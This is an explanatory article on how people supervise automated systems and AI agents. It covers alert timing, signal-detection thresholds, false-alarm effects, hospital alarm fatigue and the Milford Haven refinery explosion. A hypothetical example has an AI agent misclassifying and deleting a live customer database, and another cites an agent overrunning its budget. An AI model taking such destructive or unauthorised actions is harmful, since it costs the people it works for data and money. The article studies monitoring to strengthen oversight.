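# Signals for supervising automated systems: alerts, capacity warnings and visible decisions

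## What does a supervisor of an automated system have to know?

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Refinery controllers, pilots flying on autopilot and remote operators responsible for robotaxi fleets all work this way. Programmers do too when they hand a job to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The person is called the supervisor, or usually the "operator" in industrial sources.

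The idea comes largely from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from work in the 1970s on undersea manipulator arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and nobody could build a robot that could do the job alone, so engineers put a computer between the person and the arm. The person could teach the arm the motion for unscrewing a nut, then press a button to have the computer repeat it until the nut came free.

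Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes supervisory control as two loops. In the lower loop, a computer measures the process and adjusts it. In the upper loop, a person instructs the computer and gets reports back. The person has six tasks: plan the work, teach the computer, monitor it, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from what happened. In *Automation*, Sheridan gives nearly the same list and doubts that any single model could cover all the tasks, since they involve attention, memory, judgement and most other areas of psychology.

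Information usually passes imperfectly between the supervisor's loop and the lower computer's loop. The link may be slow or carry little data, or one person may be dividing attention among several machines. The supervisor therefore has to work from the information that gets through. If the lower computer never reports a fault, the supervisor is unlikely to know about it until it does damage.

### The time an intervention takes

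The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US reactor regulator, had a team review the research on human cognition for use in nuclear plants. The resulting framework divides an operator's work into noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, with teamwork as a fifth function. The NRC method built on that framework distinguishes the first two, which are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing cues or gathering information, and understanding means integrating the pieces. For example, a supervisor who hears a tone has noticed a cue but may not know which valve is shut.

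All four steps take time, and harm does not wait. Related NRC work looks for ways to estimate the probability that an operator needs longer than the situation allows:

P(too late) = P(time required > time available)

Both times are spreads of values, since people work at different speeds and accidents unfold at different rates.

In a hypothetical case, an agent has instructions to free storage space in a company's cloud account, and it wrongly concludes that the live database of customer orders is a leftover copy. The deletion will be irreversible in 45 seconds. A monitoring program reads the agent's plan and raises an alert after 10 seconds, which leaves 35 seconds to stop the deletion, but the supervisor is busy with something else.

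| Step | Bare alert | Alert that also shows when the database last received data |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 12 s (clock at 22) | 12 s (clock at 22) |
| Understand which database it is and whether anyone uses it | 25 s (clock at 47) | 8 s (clock at 30) |
| Decide to stop the agent | 5 s (clock at 52) | 5 s (clock at 35) |
| Press stop and wait for it to take effect | 3 s (clock at 55) | 3 s (clock at 38) |
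| Outcome | 10 s too late | 7 s to spare |

The bare alert was accurate and the supervisor made no mistake, but the data were still lost. The supervisor spent most of the time understanding the problem, and a louder alarm would not have made that faster.

A seven-second margin is also less safe than it looks. If 35 seconds are available and the time required is normally distributed with a mean of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 7, the time required will exceed the time available in about 16 percent of cases. If the time available varies just as much around its mean of 35 seconds, independently of the time required, this rises to 24 percent.

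Sometimes a signal arrives too late for a supervisor to prevent the harm. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment, detects an anomaly and starts buying computing resources to deal with it. The cost becomes visible only after the agent has overrun its budget, so Foster argues for mechanisms that predict spending and intervene before the budget runs out.

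There are also jobs in which a person can do nothing useful at the moment of action. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as examples. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a failure that develops within seconds in an industrial plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

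### Approving beforehand, or watching and interrupting

Another way to deal with the 45 seconds is to require prior approval, so that the agent stops before the deletion and waits for a person to permit it. An agent supervised by watching and interrupting carries on unless someone stops it, so if the supervisor is away, it continues its work and deletes the database. With prior approval, the supervisor's absence stalls the work but leaves the database intact.

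The ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 includes both, as well as an intermediate form in which the machine announces its action early enough for the person to veto it. Shneiderman objects that the scale runs along a single line, so every gain in automation appears to reduce human control. A well-designed device can offer a lot of automation and a lot of human control. Sheridan also had reservations, and remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

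Requiring approval slows the machine but doesn't ensure that the person controls it. To have control, the person must be able to tell a good action from a bad one in the time they are willing to spend on it. AI agents commonly ask for permission through approval prompts, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Because the machine waits for approval, supervisors don't have to respond by a deadline, but they still need a signal that is worth their attention.

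### Three questions, three kinds of signal

An anomaly alert lets a supervisor know whether something is wrong. In the invented case, it is the message at second 10. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as abnormal, but the supervisor then has to do little or none of the noticing, so an alert is well suited to someone who is looking elsewhere.

A capacity warning indicates whether the machine or the person can still cope. Before the agent plans any deletion, it might report that it has no reliable way to tell live databases from old copies. Or the control software might show that three other agents are already waiting for the same supervisor, which is relevant to fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise without letting any of them wait too long. Both warnings are useful because they come before anything has gone wrong, while there is still time to narrow the task,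 slow the machines down or find a second person.

Decision visibility means showing the supervisor what the machine is doing and why. Here, a display would show that the agent had classed the orders database as unused, and on what grounds. According to Foster, such a summary should contain the agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. The pending decisions matter most for the time budget because they are the only items the supervisor can still prevent. The display can reveal an error that no one thought to write an alert for, but only to someone who looks at it and knows enough to see what is odd.

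### Situation awareness

How quickly a supervisor gets through the four steps depends heavily on what they knew before the signal came. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as the perception and comprehension of the relevant states of the environment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley also includes projection, which is a sense of where those states are heading.

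Bainbridge described much the same thing without using the term. On this account, operators carry in their heads a set of predictions and decisions about the process that will be useful later, and very little raw data. This knowledge takes a while to build up, so operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm at an automated plant hasn't had that time to prepare, and has to either act on minimal information or spend time catching up.

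Sheridan proposes measuring a supervisor's knowledge as the uncertainty of someone with no expectations minus the supervisor's own uncertainty. If a system has sixteen possible states, someone with no expectations considers them equally likely and has log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of uncertainty. A supervisor who gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and therefore 2.5 bits of knowledge.

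That measures confidence and nothing else. A supervisor who is certain that a valve is open scores full marks on the valve even if it is shut. So Sheridan adds a second measure, calibration, which compares the supervisor's probabilities p with a reference set q, such as the truth:

C = Σ q log(q / p)

The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. It becomes infinite if the supervisor gives zero probability to something that can happen. Sheridan explains that this is reasonable because, under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. A supervisor who has ruled out a closed valve can blame every falling flow reading on a faulty meter. Long stretches of faultless operation tend to make a supervisor's expectations more definite, but good signals have to keep them accurate as well.

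### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. As the automation improves, takeovers become rarer but harder, because the situations that remain are the ones the designer could not work out how to automate.

Operators lose practice when they only monitor an automated process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice again, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own correction is causing the swings. They may also find it harder to recall what they know about the process, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated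 plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, says that even a highly motivated person can pay proper attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarms break. Operators are traditionally made to keep a log, but this works poorly because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

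Engineers install a computer to make decisions because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. A supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how useful that check is.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short conceptual paper about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. It relies on other people's studies and contains no new experiment. Its prediction is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Bainbridge notes that operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process when alarms are frequent, so the trouble should be worst in the most reliable systems, which may need the largest investment in training.

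Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, where it fits only in part. Bainbridge's operator had too little to look at and rarely intervened, whereas the user of an agent receives plans, reasoning traces, tool calls and finished output faster than anyone can review them, and has to intervene often if the agent keeps asking for permission. The loss of awareness and skill does seem to carry over, as when developers review code that they no longer know well. The evidence for agents in particular is still thin, and much of it consists of self-reports and studies of other AI tools, including one that recorded brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize. The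 distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

### Available, noticed, read correctly

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for sorting these difficulties. It describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor never observes risk directly and has to collect cues until the evidence warrants action. Monitoring then depends on three conditions.

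The first is availability, which means that the right information has to reach the supervisor in time. It doesn't when a valve is closed but has no sensor to report its position. The failure can be subtler with an AI tool that reads head scans for bleeding, an example from Gaube and colleagues. A radiologist who corrects one report at a time may never see the tool's error rate rising over months, while a safety officer with the aggregate figures can.

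The next step is detection. A cue may be on the screen but go unseen because it sits among forty others or disappears too soon. The last step is interpretation, in which the supervisor judges what the cue means and how serious it is. Earlier beliefs, experience and the expected consequences of a mistake all affect that judgement. The remedy for a missing cue is a sensor or a log. For an unnoticed cue it is fewer and better-ranked signals, and for a misread one it is training or a clearer account of what the machine is doing. If people in a control room already misread their alarms, adding more will make detection worse without improving interpretation.

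Gaube and colleagues set separate conditions for intervening. The supervisor needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that would help without unacceptable downsides. When these conditions aren't met, an organization can claim that a human is in control and hold that person responsible for harm they had no power to prevent.

Treating monitoring as signal detection also introduces a trade-off between missing real dangers and raising false alarms. Because cues are imperfect, whoever sets the threshold for an alert has to accept more of one error to reduce the other. Better equipment can ease this trade-off but seldom removes it. A monitor strict enough to catch every dangerous deletion will also flag many harmless ones, and each of those takes the supervisor the same 12 seconds to notice and the same 25 to find out that nothing is wrong.

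## How often can an alert be false before people stop responding to it?

The limit depends on whether people can check the alert and how busy they are. In laboratory experiments, many people who cannot check an alarm ignore it once half or more of the alarms are false. People who can check it, and who aren't too busy, keep responding even when nine alarms in ten are false. A supervisor watching for a rare danger usually gets a higher proportion of false alerts than that, because even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when the danger is rare.

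### Sensitivity and threshold

A monitor typically reduces its evidence to a score and sounds an alert when the score passes a threshold. An alert is a hit if the case is dangerous and a false alarm if it is harmless. If no alert sounds, a dangerous case is a miss and a harmless one is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous cases that produce an alert, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that do.

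Signal detection theory separates how well the monitor can tell the cases apart from where somebody has set the threshold. In its standard form, the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous cases follow the same curve, shifted upwards by a distance d′, which is the monitor's sensitivity. With the threshold at t,

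H = Φ(d′ − t) and F = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A monitor that catches 99 percent of dangerous cases and raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones has a threshold of 2.33 and a sensitivity of 4.65. That is very good. Some of the simulated alarms in the experiments below had sensitivities between 1 and 1.6.

Suppose this monitor screens a million AI agent actions, 100 of which are dangerous. The sensitivity is the same in every row of the table, and only the threshold changes.

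| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Dangers missed | False alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 99.9% | 5.9% | 0.1 on average | about 59,000 | 1 in 590 |
| 2.33 | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 3.37 | 90% | 0.04% | 10 | about 370 | 1 in 5 |
| 4.65 | 50% | 0.0002% | 50 | about 2 | 97 in 100 |

Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both takes a larger d′.

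### Rare dangers

The last column is the predictive value of the alert, the probability that there is a danger given that the alert sounded. It follows from Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, a share Hb of all cases are dangerous and set off an alert, while a share F(1 − b) are harmless and set one off anyway. So

predictive value = Hb / (Hb + F(1 − b))

If a system detects 99 percent of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of safe ones, and one case in 10,000 is dangerous, then about one alert in a hundred is true. The exact share is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98 percent.

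The alert is still informative. The odds of danger are 1 to 9,999 before it sounds and about 1 to 101 afterwards, a 99-fold increase. But the alert is probably false, because the odds started so low. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 harmless cases, roughly the same as the base rate of danger. Silence from this monitor is very good evidence of safety, since only about one in 990,000 silent cases is dangerous.

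*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed analytically that a warning system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate could still be wrong most of the time it sounded, because collisions are so rare. This was a problem for car makers even though radars had become cheap and reliable and engineers had accurate algorithms for detecting particular kinds of crash. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

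The same device can therefore give mostly true alarms in one place and mostly false ones in another. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used this to design the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Their simulated alarm always caught 80 percent of faults and gave false alarms on 40 percent of good items. By raising the share of faulty items from about 5 percent to about 82 percent, they raised the share of alarms that were true from 10 percent to 90 percent. A buyer who knows only a monitor's hit and false alarm rates can't work out what share of its alerts will be true.

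### Setting the threshold by cost

How many false alerts are worth putting up with depends on what each error costs. Let C be the cost of a false alert, B the loss that a true one avoids, and p the probability of danger on the evidence so far. Sounding the alert gains B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

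If a false alert and a missed danger cost the same, the monitor should sound when danger is more likely than not. If a false alert instead costs a dollar of the supervisor's time and the loss of a customer database costs $10,000, the monitor should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds one in 10,001. With the sensitivity and base rate above, the best threshold is then 2.33, and one alert in 102 is true. If the database is worth a million dollars, the best threshold drops to about 1.34. Nine percent of harmless actions then trigger an alert, and about one alert in 900 is true.

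A very serious danger therefore justifies alerts that are almost all false. Wickens and Colcombe observed in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers typically set thresholds low, accepting more false alarms, because they consider misses worse.

This calculation assumes that somebody acts on the alert, which is its weakness. If the supervisor acts on only a share r of true alerts, the share of dangers averted is H × r, and r may fall as false alerts accumulate. Suppose a monitor with a low threshold catches 99 percent of dangers, but people act on only a fifth of its alerts. They will avert about 20 percent of the dangers. If a higher threshold catches 90 percent and people act on nine tenths of the alerts, they will avert 81 percent. The higher threshold is then better, even though the monitor misses ten times as many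 dangers. The best threshold depends on how r changes with the number of false alerts, which has to be measured by experiment.

### How often people act on unreliable alarms

Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and the cry-wolf effect is a decline in compliance after many false alarms. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students controlled quality in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute came past, each with a red or green light, and the students had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it go. Meanwhile, they did mental arithmetic to order supplies. Five groups worked with alarms that were true 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, and each group learned its figure from the experimenters and from practice.

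Students gained as many points for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one, so C and B were equal and the best threshold was one half. A student with no other information should have obeyed every alarm if most were true and ignored them all if most were false.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half of the session, they acted on nearly all alarms in the two most reliable conditions and on about 16 percent in the least reliable one. On average, this looks like probability matching, in which a person acts on roughly the same share of alarms as are true. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues had found this pattern in most participants. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 70 percent of alarms are true, acting on a random 70 percent of them is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent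 of the time, while acting on all of them is right 70 percent of the time.

However, the average was misleading because the students responded very differently. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on practically all of them. An average response rate of a third may therefore describe a crew in which several people have stopped responding altogether, and whether an alarm gets a response would depend on who is on shift.

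In the second experiment, 80 new students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds and kept them from their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were true, the students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored 90 percent or more. They made the right decision on 98 percent of those alarms, compared with 82 percent for students whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time, because the latter often acted without checking. Checking also reduced the number of orders students placed. In the three least reliable conditions, they placed about 61 on average, down from about 75 in the first experiment.

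In the third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and the 60 participants checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, another 60 participants also had a third task, and those with the least reliable alarm again began to ignore most of its alarms. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90 percent. Even with the third task, checking was still the most common response when 30 percent of alarms were true.

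These results suggest that having the opportunity and time to check matters at least as much as the share of false alarms. But the students worked for less than half an hour, alarms came every minute, and the least reliable alarm was true one time in ten. A supervisor of the deletion monitor would have to check about a hundred alerts to find one danger, perhaps over several weeks. It would be optimistic to expect the same diligence for that long, particularly since people can also get worse at detecting problems over a long run of approvals.

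Manzey and colleagues draw two practical conclusions about alarms that operators cannot check. If most of the alarms are true, operators will respond to nearly all of them, so engineers may as well automate the response. If most are false and a miss would be disastrous, operators should be required to respond every time. Airlines already require this for the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which warns pilots of a nearby aircraft. A low predictive value is tolerable under this rule because pilots don't have to decide whether to respond.

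### What false alarms do to the silence

Supervisors also have to decide what to do when no alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to check or act at those times. Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between reliance and compliance, argued that compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often there is really no fault when the alarm is silent. If an alarm never misses a fault, its user has no reason to watch the gauges between alerts, even if many of the alerts are false.

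Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Participants had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and the other three had a spoken alarm.

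| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Participants' sensitivity (d′) | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | none | none | none | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

One imperfect aid gave false alarms and the other missed failures. Each was right in 60 percent of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect. Those who got false alarms detected failures less well and more slowly than participants with no aid, while those whose aid missed failures did about as well as the unaided group. Participants with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as people with a perfect aid. Participants with the aid that gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a true alarm, probably because they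 looked at the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance through joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alarm, when a participant who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. The mean error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the other two groups it was between 98 and 131. The high error with frequent false alarms is surprising because that aid never missed a failure. They concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance and do more damage overall than misses.

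Dixon and colleagues have stronger evidence on compliance than on reliance. With the false-alarm-prone aid, an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so people had reason to check the gauge before it sounded. The researchers considered this explanation but argued that checking early should have made decisions faster, and decisions became slower. Still, few workplaces have alarms that predictable, and each group had only about eight people.

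In a 2012 experiment, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used an aid that made both kinds of error, which is more realistic than an aid that makes only one. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red or green cue. They complied with red cues equally whether 75 or 95 percent of green cues were correct. The share of correct red cues, however, did affect how they treated green ones. When a quarter of the red cues were false, students showed no reliance on green cues, although 90 percent of those were correct. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, as their students mostly left green lights alone even when nine in ten red lights were false. It is therefore unsettled whether false alarms generally make people distrust the absence of an alarm.

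When an aid often gives false alarms, people can take longer both to look at the problem and to examine it. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. Under high workload, pilots with a perfect alarm first looked at the failed gauge 4.5 seconds after the alert. Pilots with a false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, and Wickens and colleagues calculated that they then spent about 7.5 seconds longer examining it than pilots with the perfect alarm. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid caught 42 percent of the failures, compared with 92 percent for pilots with no alarm. The aid had given only three false alarms and one miss during the session, though the pilots had been told beforehand that it was biased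 towards false alarms. At low workload, every group caught every failure.

Some extra false alarms can help, however. Wickens and Colcombe had two groups of 12 student pilots steer while an alert warned of aircraft that would come too close. One group's alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in each block of 80 aircraft. The other group's alert had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and four misses, and about 70 percent of its alerts were still true. Pilots with the lower threshold steered more accurately and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They responded about a second more slowly in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large improvement, and they warned against extending the result to very low thresholds.

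### The 70 percent rule

Designers who want a single number often use one from a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They estimated that an aid may be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time.

The US Federal Aviation Administration had a reason to check that figure, because controllers generally thought its Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, raised too many false alerts. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) called the earlier review informal and carried out a more formal meta-analysis of 12 studies. They put the break-even point at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent, so an aid that is right half the time could be harmful or helpful. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false alarm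 rate or the predictive value of its alerts.

"Reliability" here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including those where the aid correctly gives no alert. The deletion monitor is 99 percent reliable by this measure, although 99 percent of its alerts are false. A broken monitor that never sounded would score 99.99 percent. Rein and colleagues found that the Conflict Probe scored above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none of them.

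In most of the laboratory studies described here, faults are common, so a reliable aid's alerts are usually true. When the danger is rare, even a reliable aid's alerts can be mostly false. Reliability can also be a poor guide to how much an aid helps, even when faults are common. The two imperfect aids that Dixon and colleagues tested were both 60 percent reliable, but participants did worse with one than with no aid, while the other made little difference.

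Aids above the supposed limit tend to help. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that people discriminated better with aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable. Earlier studies had found that people get much less out of such aids than an ideal user would. The students in the blurred-image experiment would have scored higher if they had simply followed the cues. People may therefore ignore too many alerts from good monitors as well as bad ones.

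### Hospital monitors

Intensive-care units are prone to false alarms because emergencies are rare and staff dare not set alarm thresholds too high. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 31 days in five adult units at the University of California, San Francisco. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

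Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and found 88.8 percent of them false. This figure covers only those six types, though it is often repeated as if it applied to all hospital alarms, and one patient with a weak signal in most leads produced 45 percent of the alarms. About 32 percent of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97 percent of those for a slow ventricular rhythm.

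Many true alarms also needed no response. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding the 334 episodes, about one tachycardia alarm in 290 required treatment.

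Drew and colleagues traced many alarms to ordinary causes. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat at about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and because nobody adjusted the default limit of 130, the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Movement such as toothbrushing can look like a lethal rhythm in six of the seven available electrical traces, and the bedside screen may not show the seventh, which is clean.

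They counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, and the evidence on responses is less exact. After a widely publicized patient death in 2010, nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the low-heart-rate alarms that preceded the cardiac arrest, and federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that 85 to 99 percent of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant and that responding to alarms takes up 35 percent of a nurse's working time. It links the overload to delayed responses and ignored alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, points out that a nurse may also have to rank alarms from several patients at once.

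To reduce the number of alarms in hospitals, Drew and colleagues recommended that monitors use all the available traces, prompt staff to adjust limits to the patient, and wait before sounding some alarms. In one 16-bed cardiac unit they studied, monitors raised 6,196 alarms for shifts in the part of the heart trace that can reveal a lack of blood to the heart muscle. The clinical criterion requires a shift to last at least a minute, and 91 percent of the alarms were shorter. Waiting a minute would have eliminated those alarms but delayed the rest by a minute, leaving staff less time to respond.

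Software could also filter out false alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) presents an algorithm that recognizes them from their context. It cites an older count from a children's intensive-care unit, where staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week. They judged 68 percent false, attributed 26 percent to their own handling of the patient or equipment, and changed the treatment after 5 percent.

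A filter would have to remove most of the false alarms to make the remaining ones much more likely to be true. If 88.8 percent of alarms are false and software removes half of the false ones without losing any true ones, nurses hear 44 percent fewer alarms, but four in five are still false. For half of the remaining alarms to be true, the software would have to remove about 87 percent of the false ones. A quieter ward may be worthwhile in itself, but only a trial that measures nurses' response times and patient deaths can establish that a filter improves them, which a reduction in alarms or a good score on recorded data can't do.

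### Alerts that state a likelihood

A monitor whose alarm is either on or off discards most of the information in its score, because it gives the same alarm for a case just over the threshold as for an almost certain danger. A graded alert keeps some of that information, for example by showing amber for a possible danger and red for a likely one.

In theory, this should help most when dangers are rare. With its threshold at 2.33, the deletion monitor raises about 10,100 alerts per million actions, and 99 of them are true. If engineers add a red level above 3.37, about 460 of those alerts become red. These include 90 of the 100 dangers, so roughly one in five is true. The other 9,600 or so are amber and contain only nine dangers, or one in about 1,070. The supervisor can deal with the red alerts at once and let software hold the amber actions for a later check. The monitor still reports the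 same 99 dangers, but the alerts that need immediate attention are about 20 times as likely to be true as alerts were with the single threshold.

Experiments on graded alarms have given mixed results. Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that graded alarms helped people with the task the alarms were for when they also had a hard tracking task to do. In a 2002 experiment without a second task, St. John and Manes found that the alarms improved accuracy in a visual search. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms have significantly improved decisions when people had no other information.

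Wickens and Colcombe found that three alert levels had no general benefit over two for their student pilots. In one experiment, the pilots responded faster with three levels when steering was easy but slower when it was hard, and they steered slightly less accurately. The middle level indicated that an aircraft would pass close to the limit, on one side or the other, and interpreting it may have taken some of the pilots' attention.

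Their grades also added little information, so a pilot would have gained almost nothing by trusting the top level more than an ordinary two-level alert. In the first experiment, the two-level alert was true 78 percent of the time, while the three-level alert was true 81 percent of the time at its top level and 48 percent at its middle level. In the second experiment, the top level was true 71 percent of the time and the two-level alert 72 percent.

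Better wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, found that people performed similarly with binary cues and graded judgements. It also tested several formats for the grades, including raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid improved people's decisions in every format, but they always used its information inefficiently. Even someone who uses the grades inefficiently could benefit from them in the deletion example, because the gap between one in five and one in 1,070 is far wider than the gap between 81 and 48 percent that the student pilots had to work with.

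## How many alerts can one person handle?

Industrial guidance puts the limit at about ten alarms in ten minutes. In experiments, professional operators who had nothing else to do kept up with as many as 25 alarms in ten minutes and fell behind at 30. In some accidents, alarms have arrived several times faster than that. At that rate, an operator can miss the important ones even if none of the alarms are false.

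### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut down most of the plant that morning but kept the catalytic cracker running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the UK safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what followed. A valve at the outlet of one vessel had shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off waste gas.

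A drum in front of the flare was supposed to catch any liquid. Years earlier, the refinery had replaced the drum's fast automatic pump-out with a slower system that recycled the liquid (Marsh, 2020, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*). The drum overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded pipe that was not designed for it. The pipe broke about five hours after the lightning strike. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded. The accident injured 26 people but killed no one, since few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery was shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

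In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative, and it didn't distinguish the safety-critical ones. The screens also gave no overview of the process. Marsh recommends that such screens include mass balance data, which compare what enters each part of the plant with what leaves it. That comparison would have given the operators a chance to notice that liquid was accumulating, whatever valve position the display showed.

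Besides the alarms, HSE cited poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the valve would still have appeared to be open. HSE recommended that safety-critical alarms stand out from the rest, that operators not have more alarms than they can monitor, and that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on someone responding to an alarm.

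### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

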